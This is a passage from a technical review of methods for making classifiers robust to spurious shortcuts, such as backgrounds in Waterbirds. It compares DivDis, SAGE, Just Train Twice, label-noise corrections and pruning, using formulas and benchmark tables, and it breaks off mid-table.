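Lee, Yao and Finn conclude that when two features predict the labels equally well, an engineer should train several classifiers that use different features, then choose among them. This requires two things that Just Train Twice doesn't use in training: unlabelled examples for which the features predict different labels, and a little information about which classifier is right.

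DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. With heads $f_1,\dots,f_N$, it minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled training data, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the *mutual information* between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled data,

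$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the proportion of unlabelled examples for which head $i$ predicts class $a$ and head $j$ predicts class $b$. It is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's.

Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in a set of unlabelled bird pictures. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and the mutual information between their predictions is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If one uses the background and the other uses the bird, each pair of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is zero. A head that reversed the background head's answers would always disagree with it without using a new feature. The mutual information between the two would still be $\log 2$, which is why DivDis rewards independence instead of disagreement.

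But a head can be independent of every other head simply by predicting "landbird" for every unlabelled picture. The third term, $R$, prevents this by penalising a head whose predicted classes occur in very different proportions from those the engineer expects.

After training, DivDis picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, asks a person to label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee, Yao and Finn used 16 labels in most experiments. In one experiment on images that combine a digit with a small photograph, a single label was enough. If the engineer labels random examples instead, their bound says that

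$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to choose the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the two best heads. For two heads that differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give at least 95% confidence.

On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, while an ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Choosing the better of those two networks with the same labelling procedure raised the figure only to 36.0%. So the gain comes from making the heads differ, since separately trained networks tend to learn the same simple feature. With four labels, DivDis also did better than both ordinary training with 128 added counterexamples and retraining a network's last layer on 128 labelled images.

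DivDis still needs counterexamples, but in the unlabelled data rather than the labelled data. Its unlabelled data was the original Waterbirds validation set, in which 599 of the 1,199 images are counterexamples, according to the counts Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) give in *SAGE*. Needing counterexamples only in the unlabelled data is an improvement for an engineer who can easily collect pictures from the place where she'll use the classifier.

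A medical example shows how much the unlabelled data matters. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to rely on the drain. Lee, Yao and Finn found that DivDis raised the AUC for sick patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. To get this small gain, they chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed drains, which required someone to check for drains first.

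DivDis may also miss the core feature if several simpler ones are available. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph, and all four predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the photograph. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so no head had learned much about the photograph, although a network trained for that feature could reach 68.7%.

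When the labelled data does contain counterexamples, using them directly can work better than DivDis. On standard CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. On standard Waterbirds the two were about equal, with 85.6% for DivDis and 86.7% for Just Train Twice.

### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, which trains one classifier in the ordinary way and then trains a second to disagree with it on every unlabelled example. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in the unlabelled data and measured the accuracy of each method's best classifier.

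DivDis did best when the shortcut was right half the time, and D-BAT did best when it was always wrong, because DivDis rewards classifiers for giving independent answers and D-BAT rewards them for disagreeing. When the shortcut is right half the time, classifiers based on the bird and the background give independent answers, but they agree on half the pictures, which D-BAT penalises. When the shortcut is always wrong, the two classifiers disagree on every picture, but their answers are perfectly dependent, which DivDis penalises.

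Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix moved away from the best one. If the shortcut is right on every unlabelled example, both methods should perform at chance, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two features. The Waterbirds validation set has almost exactly the mix that suits DivDis, so the 82.4% is probably close to the best case.

Replacing the best network (architecture and pretraining) with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis with its second-best network scored 49.4% on the worst group when it used two classifier heads. With three, four or five heads it scored between 48% and 52%, so adding heads didn't make up for a less suitable network.

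Benoit and colleagues also prove that classifiers can disagree with one another on the unlabelled data without any of them being accurate. For $n$ unlabelled examples in two classes, there is a set of $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the training data, any two of which agree on at most half of the unlabelled examples, and none of which is right on more than half of them. Many classifiers are independent of the background, and DivDis works on Waterbirds because one that uses the bird happens to be easy for the network to learn. The same simplicity bias that leads ordinary training to use the background therefore also has to lead the second head to use the bird.

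In one experiment, the best network for D-BAT depended on the unlabelled data. With the same training set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and an image network 56.7% when D-BAT used one unlabelled set. With another unlabelled set, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%. An engineer can't easily choose the better network in advance, because she would need to know which shortcut each network tends to learn and how often that shortcut holds in her unlabelled data.

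### Making the missing examples

A third option is to create counterexamples, and an easy way to do this is to blend existing images. *SelecMix*, a 2022 method by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, averages pairs of training examples that have the same label but different shortcut cues, or different labels but similar cues. In Waterbirds, that could mean blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The method finds these pairs with the help of an auxiliary model that tends to learn shortcuts first. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, neither kind of pair exists, except where the backgrounds vary within a class. So blending can add to a small supply of counterexamples but can do little when there are none.

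Image generators bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. Luo and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a 2024 method that uses a language model and image editing to identify suspected shortcuts, then generates pictures without those shortcuts. These pictures are closer to bias-free examples than to counterexamples in the strict sense.

Luo and colleagues' own method, SAGE, works without naming the shortcut. It sorts the images of each class into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to produce pictures from a given class and cluster. It then generates as many images as the original training set contains, favouring rare clusters. It also generates a second set, balanced across clusters, to retrain the classifier's last layer.

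The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The three middle columns come from single runs without last-layer retraining. For the "unguided images" column, Stable Diffusion received only the class name.

| Dataset | Original data | Unguided images added | SAGE images added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| CelebA | 44.6 | 44.1 | 49.8 | 85.7 |
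| MetaShift | 64.2 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 79.1 |

Images generated without guidance help little or do harm, perhaps because the generator also tends to draw waterbirds on water. SAGE's additional training images raise accuracy by 4 to 6 points. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the remaining gain comes from retraining the last layer. When Luo and colleagues trained on the original Waterbirds data and used generated images only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy reached 88.6%.

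On Waterbirds, SAGE still depends on counterexamples in the original data. Two of the clusters it enlarges consist of birds on the unusual background and have only 25 training images each. Without those images, there would be no such cluster to enlarge. The clusters also don't always match the shortcut. In Waterbirds, 93.7% of the images share the majority background of their cluster, but putting each class into a single cluster would give 86%. The clusters separate men from women much more clearly in CelebA, where 98.2% of the images share the majority gender of their cluster, compared with 58% if each class were a single cluster.

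The version of MetaShift that Luo and colleagues used has no counterexamples in its training set. All the cats are on beds or sofas, and all the dogs are with benches or bikes. The generated images still raised accuracy, perhaps because Stable Diffusion had already learned from other pictures what cats and dogs look like. However, every test picture shows an animal on or near a shelf, a background that never appears in training. The classifier therefore became more accurate on an unfamiliar background, but it wasn't tested on a misleading one, such as a bike in a picture of a cat.

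### How common shortcuts are in real data

Most of these experiments use benchmarks in which nearly every example contains a cue that strongly predicts a class. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real datasets seldom look like this. They define two measures. The *magnitude* of a shortcut value $a$, such as a water background, is the divergence between the distribution of labels in the whole dataset and their distribution among examples with that value:

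$$\rho_a=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}.$$

It is zero if the value carries no information about the label. The *prevalence* of the shortcut is the share of examples whose value exceeds some threshold in magnitude.

The standard benchmarks differ substantially under these definitions, based on the training counts given earlier. For MultiNLI, the calculation groups the labels into two classes, contradiction and non-contradiction.

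| Dataset | Shortcut value | Share of examples | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water | 26% | 0.96 |
| Waterbirds | land | 74% | 0.43 |
| CelebA, blond hair | man | 42% | 0.18 |
| CelebA, blond hair | woman | 58% | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | negation word | 7% | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | no negation word | 93% | below 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 for Waterbirds, 0.42 for CelebA and 0.07 for MultiNLI. Kuang and colleagues report 0.08 for COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. They report 0.15 for COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for convicted criminals in which race is the shortcut. The benchmarks built for debiasing research all have a prevalence of 1.

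They also give a general reason to expect low values. Suppose half the photographs in a set show a man, 5% show a skateboard, and every skateboarder is a man. Then only 10% of the photographs of men show a skateboard, so seeing a man is weak evidence of a skateboard. Both values of a two-valued shortcut can predict the label strongly only if each is about as common as the class it goes with. Even then, the rarer value will be the stronger predictor unless the classes are balanced. Researchers can arrange this when they construct a benchmark, but it seldom happens by chance.

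The evidence is still thin because it covers only a handful of datasets, each with one shortcut that researchers already knew about. A dataset may contain other shortcuts that nobody has labelled. CelebA is also a real dataset, but Kuang and colleagues find that it resembles the artificial benchmarks when heavy makeup is the label and gender is the shortcut.

When prevalence is low, most examples have no useful shortcut cue, and the biased model can reduce its loss on them only by learning the core feature. It then predicts them well, so Learning from Failure gives them low weights, although they are good examples to learn from. Kuang and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked the weights during training. The next table gives accuracy on balanced test sets for different kinds of training data. A strong cue goes with its class 98% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time.

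| Training data | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Colored MNIST: Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10: Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten cues strong | 53.4 | 64.6 | 35.4 | 39.0 |
| One cue strong | 89.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| All ten cues weak | 91.7 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| No correlation | 94.1 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 52.0 |

Learning from Failure helps only in the first row. In the other rows it lowers accuracy by 9 to 27 points, including on data with no shortcut. Applying it as a precaution could therefore make a good classifier much worse.

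Ordinary training does surprisingly well in the second row. On Colored MNIST it correctly classifies 85.2% of unseen counterexamples to the one strong colour, compared with 48.5% when all ten colours are strong. The training set has very few counterexamples to that colour, but it has many images whose colour barely predicts the digit. In this experiment, the network mostly didn't rely on the strong colour when it appeared, though in principle it could have done so while still learning digits from the other images. So a dataset may need fewer counterexamples than the benchmarks suggest if it has plenty of examples without a useful shortcut cue.

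Kuang and colleagues propose destroying the core feature in the biased model's inputs so that the model can't learn it. For images, they cut each picture into patches and shuffle them, which removes the object's shape but keeps colour and texture. With one strong colour shortcut, this change raises the average accuracy of Learning from Failure from 63.3% to 89.1%, slightly below the 89.8% of ordinary training. On counterexamples to that shortcut, the modified method reaches 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training. However, the engineer has to know that the core feature is a shape and the shortcut isn't.

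Just Train Twice has had mixed results on real data. In Kuang and colleagues' experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 76.4% to 73.0%. This fits the difference in the prevalence of counterexamples between the two datasets. However, Liu and colleagues found a gain of about five points on MultiNLI from a much lower baseline of 67.9%, so tuning could also explain the disagreement.

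### Checking a particular dataset

If an engineer suspects a particular shortcut, she can find out whether counterexamples exist by labelling the shortcut in a random sample of each class. When a fraction $r$ of a class consists of counterexamples, a sample of

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r)}$$

images will include at least one with 95% probability. In Waterbirds, 5% of the waterbirds are on land, so 59 pictures of waterbirds would be enough. For a rate of 1%, she would need about 300, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. The same labels let her estimate the magnitude and prevalence of the shortcut, which would warn her if most of the data has no useful shortcut cue.

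A practitioner has to train models to find out whether there are enough counterexamples. She could label the shortcut throughout the training set, set aside some counterexamples for testing, and train with correct group weights on all the remaining counterexamples, then half, then a quarter. If accuracy on the test counterexamples is still rising steeply at the full number, the dataset has too few, and collecting more would probably help more than finding the existing ones more accurately. If correct weights bring no improvement over ordinary training, weights guessed from a first model's mistakes are unlikely to do better. Nam and colleagues' results for group DRO are a version of this test on artificial data.

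The full test requires the group labels that retraining on hard examples is supposed to make unnecessary, so it is best used on a few representative datasets. It also doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody suspects. In that case, the engineer's best option is to test the classifier on labelled data from a different source, such as another hospital, where the shortcut may no longer hold.

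## Are the hard examples the counterexamples?

A dataset can contain plenty of counterexamples that the biased model fails to single out. Liu and colleagues checked this for Just Train Twice using group labels, which the method itself doesn't use for the training set. On each dataset, they measured *recall* and *precision* for the group on which ordinary training does worst. Recall is the percentage of that group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the percentage of the error set that comes from that group. The last column shows what they call the group's *enrichment*, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data.

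| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 |

Supporters can point to the recall and the enrichment, since the error set captures most of the worst group and contains it at up to 16 times the normal rate. Critics can point to the precision, because at least four fifths of every error set comes from other groups. Both readings are correct, and they are compatible because the worst group is so small. If a group makes up a share $b$ of the data, and the biased model misclassifies a share $r$ of that group and a share $f$ of everything else, then

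$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

On Waterbirds, the biased model misclassifies only about 4.5% of the images outside the worst group ($f$). But there are 85 times as many of these images as there are in the worst group, so the model's errors on them outnumber its errors on the worst group by four to one. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the model could misclassify only 1% of the images outside the worst group.

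### What the error sets contain

Precision for a single group doesn't count the counterexamples in other groups. Liu and colleagues also report the enrichment of every group, and multiplying a group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives its share of the error set. These are the approximate shares for Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set | Recall |
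|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |

Counterexamples make up about 45% of the error set, compared with 5% of the training data. However, the set contains only about half of the 240 counterexamples, because the biased model classifies most landbirds on water correctly. More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which are aligned with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an early model probably leans towards predicting "landbird".

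CelebA shows the same pattern more strongly. Only 15% of the people in the training set are blond, and blond women make up about three quarters of the error set. Liu and colleagues count blond women as aligned with the shortcut, but the most accurate rule based on gender alone misclassifies them. The share of counterexamples in this error set therefore depends on which rule we call the shortcut.

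On CivilComments, the error set has little to do with the shortcut. Toxic comments appear in it at about 8.5 times their normal rate whichever identity they mention, while non-toxic comments that mention an identity appear at less than a tenth of their normal rate. A classifier that treated identity words as a sign of toxicity would misclassify many of those non-toxic comments. This biased model seems to have learned to predict "non-toxic" almost every time, so its error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. That fits Liu and colleagues' observation that balancing the classes works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

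The MultiNLI error set is the least selective. The recall and enrichment imply that it contains about 30% of the training data, and no group has an enrichment above 2.2. But it largely leaves out contradictions with a negation word, which have an enrichment of 0.19.

### The mix of groups and the individual pictures

When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, which suggests that these images were not only contamination. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

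The group counts suggest why the removal does harm. The next table shows the percentage of waterbirds among the images with each background, after repeating every image in the error set 100 times, as Liu and colleagues did.

| Training data | Waterbirds among images with water | Waterbirds among images with land |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 2% |
| With the full error set repeated | 68% | 56% |
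| Without waterbirds on water in the error set | 13% | 56% |

With the full error set, the background is a weak predictor of the class. If the waterbirds on water are removed from it, nearly all the repeated images with water show landbirds, so the correlation reverses and water predicts "landbird". A smaller upsampling factor might have avoided this. In a closely related experiment, Liu and colleagues note that they kept the factor they had tuned for the full error set.

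They also upweighted only the counterexamples, which they found using true group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% that Just Train Twice reached with an error set that also contained other examples. On CelebA, part of the reason must be that their counterexamples include the non-blond women, who are already the largest group. They also note that true group labels would let an engineer choose a separate weight for each group, which works much better.

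The swap experiment suggests that an image's group matters more than how hard the image is. But it is a weak test for the most important group, waterbirds on land, because the error set already contains 49 of the 56 images in that group. Any replacement set of 49 must reuse at least 42 of them.

In a coarser swap, Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned images in the error set with random aligned images, and worst-group accuracy fell significantly. Most aligned images in Waterbirds are landbirds on land, so the swap changed the aligned part of the error set from nearly all waterbirds to mostly landbirds. Replacing the counterexamples with random counterexamples did little harm. These results also suggest that, on Waterbirds, the biased model is useful mainly because it gives roughly the right groups more weight.

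### Wrong labels

A biased model also gets an example "wrong" when the label itself is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, a share $c$ of the examples are counterexamples, and annotators make random mistakes on a share $\eta$ of the labels. A model that uses only the shortcut will disagree with the label on the correctly labelled counterexamples and on the mislabelled aligned examples. The share of real counterexamples in its error set is therefore

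$$\frac{c(1-\eta)}{c(1-\eta)+(1-c)\eta}.$$

If wrong labels are as common as counterexamples, half of the error set is real counterexamples. In Waterbirds, where counterexamples make up 5% of the training data, the share is 84% if 1% of labels are wrong and 32% if 10% are wrong. At 10%, the error set would contain about 216 real counterexamples and 456 mislabelled images, including about 350 landbirds on land labelled as waterbirds. Giving the mislabelled images more weight would teach the final model false information about the birds themselves.

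*Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) cites earlier work that found up to 40% of labels were wrong in image datasets annotated by people. In the paper's experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, a label error rate of 10% was enough to impair methods based on high loss.

Training the biased model with a loss that resists wrong labels still leaves mislabelled images in the error set. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that such a model predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, so its prediction disagrees with the recorded label. Methods that keep only the examples with the highest loss make the problem worse, because those examples are the most likely to have wrong labels.

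Oh and colleagues select examples by the model's uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy depends on the picture but not on its recorded label. A model will be confident about a landbird on land, so the entropy is low even if the label is wrong. On a waterbird on land, the bird and the background point to different classes, which should make the model uncertain. For a simplified linear model with many features, Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are more common among examples with high loss than in the data as a whole, but no more common among the most uncertain examples.

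The entropy method works only if the first model is uncertain about counterexamples. A model that relied entirely on the background would misclassify a waterbird on land with high confidence, so its entropy would be low. Oh and colleagues therefore penalise overconfidence, while Learning from Failure trains the biased model to make confident predictions. Stromberg and colleagues report that the entropy method does worse than its competitors when few labels are wrong.

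Their own remedy is to correct the labels before selecting any examples. It gives each example the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's *feature space*, where each input is a point whose coordinates are the values the network computes just before its last layer. Images of the same class tend to form tight clusters there, so a mislabelled image usually has correctly labelled neighbours. The engineer can then apply a method that selects hard examples and retrains only the last layer.

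Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compared several methods after flipping training labels at random. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. AFR retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to examples with high loss.

| Dataset | Method | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
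| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | Label correction | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | Label correction | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | Jo and colleagues | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

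With 10% of the labels flipped, AFR loses about 30 points on Waterbirds. Group DRO also declines sharply despite having group labels, because it too gives more weight where the loss is high. Label correction reduces the damage at that level by roughly half or more. But when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only among the counterexamples on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of label correction fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong. The higher rate affects about 144 images, or 3% of the training set. Once most of the labels in a small group are wrong, a vote among neighbours from that group will confirm the errors.

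Jo and colleagues' own method chooses examples without using the loss. It uses *optimal transport* to compare the training images with a reference set of validation images, mainly counterexamples. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for moving a point grows with the distance. For each training image $i$, the calculation gives a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total penalty would rise if that image had slightly more weight. The image's training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" lies far from the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight.

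On Waterbirds, this method still reached 78.3% when 60% of the counterexamples had wrong labels. But it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels, and the standard one for Waterbirds contains more counterexamples than the training set. The result is good evidence that loss is a poor guide to counterexamples when labels are unreliable, but it doesn't give an engineer without known counterexamples a better way to find them.

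### Groups that are hard without a shortcut

Some examples are hard because their group is hard for the network to classify. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun built a two-class task in which this is the only source of difficulty. One class combined flowers with medium-sized mammals, and the other combined aquatic mammals with carnivores. Flowers are easy to tell from aquatic mammals, but medium-sized mammals are hard to tell from carnivores. The easy and hard groups had equally many images, and an image's group didn't predict its class.

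The network still learned the easy group much faster. It eventually fitted all the training images in both groups, but its test accuracy remained lower on the hard group. An error set from early in training would therefore consist mostly of medium-sized mammals and carnivores, none of which are counterexamples.

Bell and Sagun also measured whether training on both groups together widens the accuracy gap between them. They compared the gap in a jointly trained network with the gap between two networks trained on one group each. Over 30 such tasks, joint training made the gap about 1.2 times as large for a standard image network. The ratio of the two gaps peaked early in training and then settled slightly above one, so early stopping, which Just Train Twice requires, also exaggerates this kind of difficulty.

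Supporters can reply that upweighting may help a hard group anyway. Bell and Sagun tested this by training a network to estimate age on FairFace, a set of face photographs. They balanced the data by race annotation and gave every group the same distribution of ages. The network did worst on faces annotated as black, and sampling those twice as often narrowed the gap. Adding about 60% more of them narrowed it further.

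So an error set can improve worst-group accuracy without containing counterexamples. But if the aim is to remove a shortcut, examples from a hard group take weight away from counterexamples, and worst-group accuracy can rise while the model still uses the shortcut. Two biased models could also produce quite different error sets from the same data, since Bell and Sagun found that different kinds of model only partly agree on which pairs of categories are hard.

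### Several shortcuts at once

An error set can reveal only the shortcuts that the biased model has learned. Suppose waterbird photographs often carry a photographer's logo, and the presence or absence of the logo predicts the class correctly in 90% of images on either background. An engineer upweights counterexamples to the background shortcut until the background no longer predicts the class. The logo still predicts the class correctly 90% of the time in the weighted data, so the final model is more likely to use it.

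The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites experimental evidence from Li and colleagues that mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on others. Ravichander and colleagues found the same in language experiments when they withheld one of two shortcuts from the biased model.

Supporters have two answers. One is to use a biased model that captures many shortcuts at once, as Utama and colleagues do, and the other is to uncover the shortcuts one after another, as Sebra does. Either may help with shortcuts that are easier to learn than the core feature. With either, the engineer can't tell when she has found the last shortcut, and the survey notes that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

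### Hard examples that carry the shortcut

The methods described so far give hard examples more weight. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) sometimes get good results by deleting them instead.

They ranked the undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs by how badly a network predicted them early in training. They then drew a line through the middle of each of 100 images from one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). At test time, they drew the same line on images from another class and counted how often the network assigned them to the first class.

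When the 100 training images were the easiest in their class, the network misclassified almost none of the test images with the line, but when they were the hardest, it misclassified nearly all of them. In both cases the network learned to use the line early in training, but with the easy images it later stopped relying on the line.

This is probably because a network can bring the loss on an easy image close to zero using the object alone, so also using the line would barely reduce it further. On a hard image, using the line is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Most of the reliance on a shortcut therefore comes from aligned examples whose core feature is hard to learn.

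Mulchandani and Kim found the same in a face task. They trained a network to recognise gender on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97% of the easiest ones made no difference.

Whether this conflicts with upweighting depends on how strong the shortcut is. In the glasses task, the shortcut is too weak to make men with glasses noticeably easier for the network to classify, so they appear at every level of difficulty. Mulchandani and Kim could therefore reduce the network's reliance on glasses by deleting the hardest images in each class, without knowing who wore glasses. Upweighting those images would probably have made the problem worse, because the training set had no women with glasses to upweight.

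A strong shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, makes nearly all the aligned images easy, and many of the hardest images are counterexamples. Deleting them would remove the evidence against the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim agree that their simple method isn't suitable here. They instead use group labels to delete only aligned images whose core feature is hard to learn. They report worst-group accuracies of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% and 72.6% for Just Train Twice, which needs group labels only for validation.

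More than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of aligned images that are hard for the biased model, and Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest that upweighting these should increase reliance on the background. If so, Liu and colleagues should have raised worst-group accuracy by swapping them for random waterbirds on water, which would be easier on average, but it fell by 0.7 points. That change is too small to be conclusive, but it gives no sign that the hard aligned images do more harm than easier ones would.

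The two situations call for opposite treatment of the hardest examples, so an engineer has to know how strong the shortcut is before she can choose.

### Distance in feature space

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for counterexamples by their position in the feature space of a trained network. The method averages the points of each class to find its centre, then flags every example closer to the centre of another class than to its own. If the network represents the background more strongly than the bird, a waterbird on land will be closer to the landbirds' centre.

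They prove that this works for a simple model of the data. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and a shortcut value $a=\pm1$ that matches the label with probability $\rho$. The shortcut has strength $B$ in the feature space and the core feature has strength 1, so the point is $x=(Ba,\,y)$, leaving out coordinates that contain only noise. The centre of class $y$ is then

$$C_y=\big((2\rho-1)By,\ y\big).$$

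The centre of the other class is $-C_y$. The squared distance to the example's own centre minus that to the other centre is

$$\|x-C_y\|^2-\|x+C_y\|^2=-4\,x\cdot C_y=-4\big[(2\rho-1)B^2ay+1\big].$$

For an aligned example, $ay=1$, and the difference is always negative. For a counterexample, $ay=-1$, and the difference is positive only if

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

This has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early losses to separate the two kinds of example, with $B^2$ as the shortcut's strength and 1 as the core feature's. The method doesn't depend on when the network learned each feature, but it still needs the shortcut to be stronger than the core feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work well for weaker biases.

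It also still relies partly on hard examples. It flags exactly the examples that a classifier would get wrong by assigning each point to the nearest class centre, so the flagged examples are the errors of a different biased model. It would also flag a mislabelled landbird on land.

After flagging examples, Li and colleagues average the centres of the flagged and unflagged examples in each class, which should cancel out the shortcut. They learn a transformation that moves each class towards this average, then retrain the classifier on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples. They keep a flagged example only if it lies closer to its own class after the transformation. This should also exclude many mislabelled images, because a mislabelled landbird still resembles other landbirds once the background no longer counts.

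Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. These results average 4.6 points higher than those of Just Train Twice, and more than half of that difference comes from CivilComments. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for Just Train Twice and 31.2% for ordinary training.

The choice of examples matters. When Li and colleagues replaced the flagged and unflagged groups with random ones on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.0%, barely above the 72.6% from ordinary training. However, they learned the transformation from validation data, and counterexamples are much easier to find in the balanced Waterbirds validation set than in the training set.

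### Auditing an error set

An engineer who suspects a particular shortcut can check an error set before she relies on it. She draws one random sample from it and another from the rest of the training data, then records each example's shortcut value and whether its label is correct. With 400 examples from a large error set, her estimate of the share of counterexamples will usually be within five percentage points. The number of counterexamples outside the error set is harder to estimate. In Waterbirds, a sample of 400 images from outside the error set would contain only about 11 counterexamples.

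She can use these figures to calculate how well the shortcut would predict the label after upweighting, as in the Waterbirds table above. If the shortcut would barely predict the label, the error set has a suitable mix of groups, even if its precision is low. If the correlation would reverse, the upweighting factor is too high or the mix is wrong. If mislabelled examples outnumber the counterexamples, she should correct the labels first.

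To find out whether the counterexamples are responsible for any improvement, she has to train another final model as a control, replacing the error set with a random set that has the same number of examples from each class. If the control does as well on a test set with group labels, the improvement comes from balancing the classes. On CivilComments, the two sets would be almost identical, because the error set contains nearly all the toxic comments and little else.

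She should also test the final model on counterexamples to any other shortcut she suspects, in case it now relies on that one instead. All of these checks require her to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, unless she can find one by perturbing the inputs and watching how the predictions change.

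## Can the data alone show which feature is the shortcut?

An engineer who suspects that the background is the shortcut can label some backgrounds and check. If she doesn't suspect any particular feature, she has only the inputs, the labels and the behaviour of networks trained on them. Retraining on hard examples then treats whatever the biased model learned first as the shortcut. Critics have a proof that the data can't justify this step.

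### Two tasks with the same training data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset with two features and a label, each of which is 0 or 1. Half of the examples come from each of two *environments*, which are settings for collecting data, such as two hospitals. The dataset doesn't record which example came from which environment. Two processes could have produced the dataset, and the table shows how often each feature matches the label under each process.

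| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is the core feature | 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
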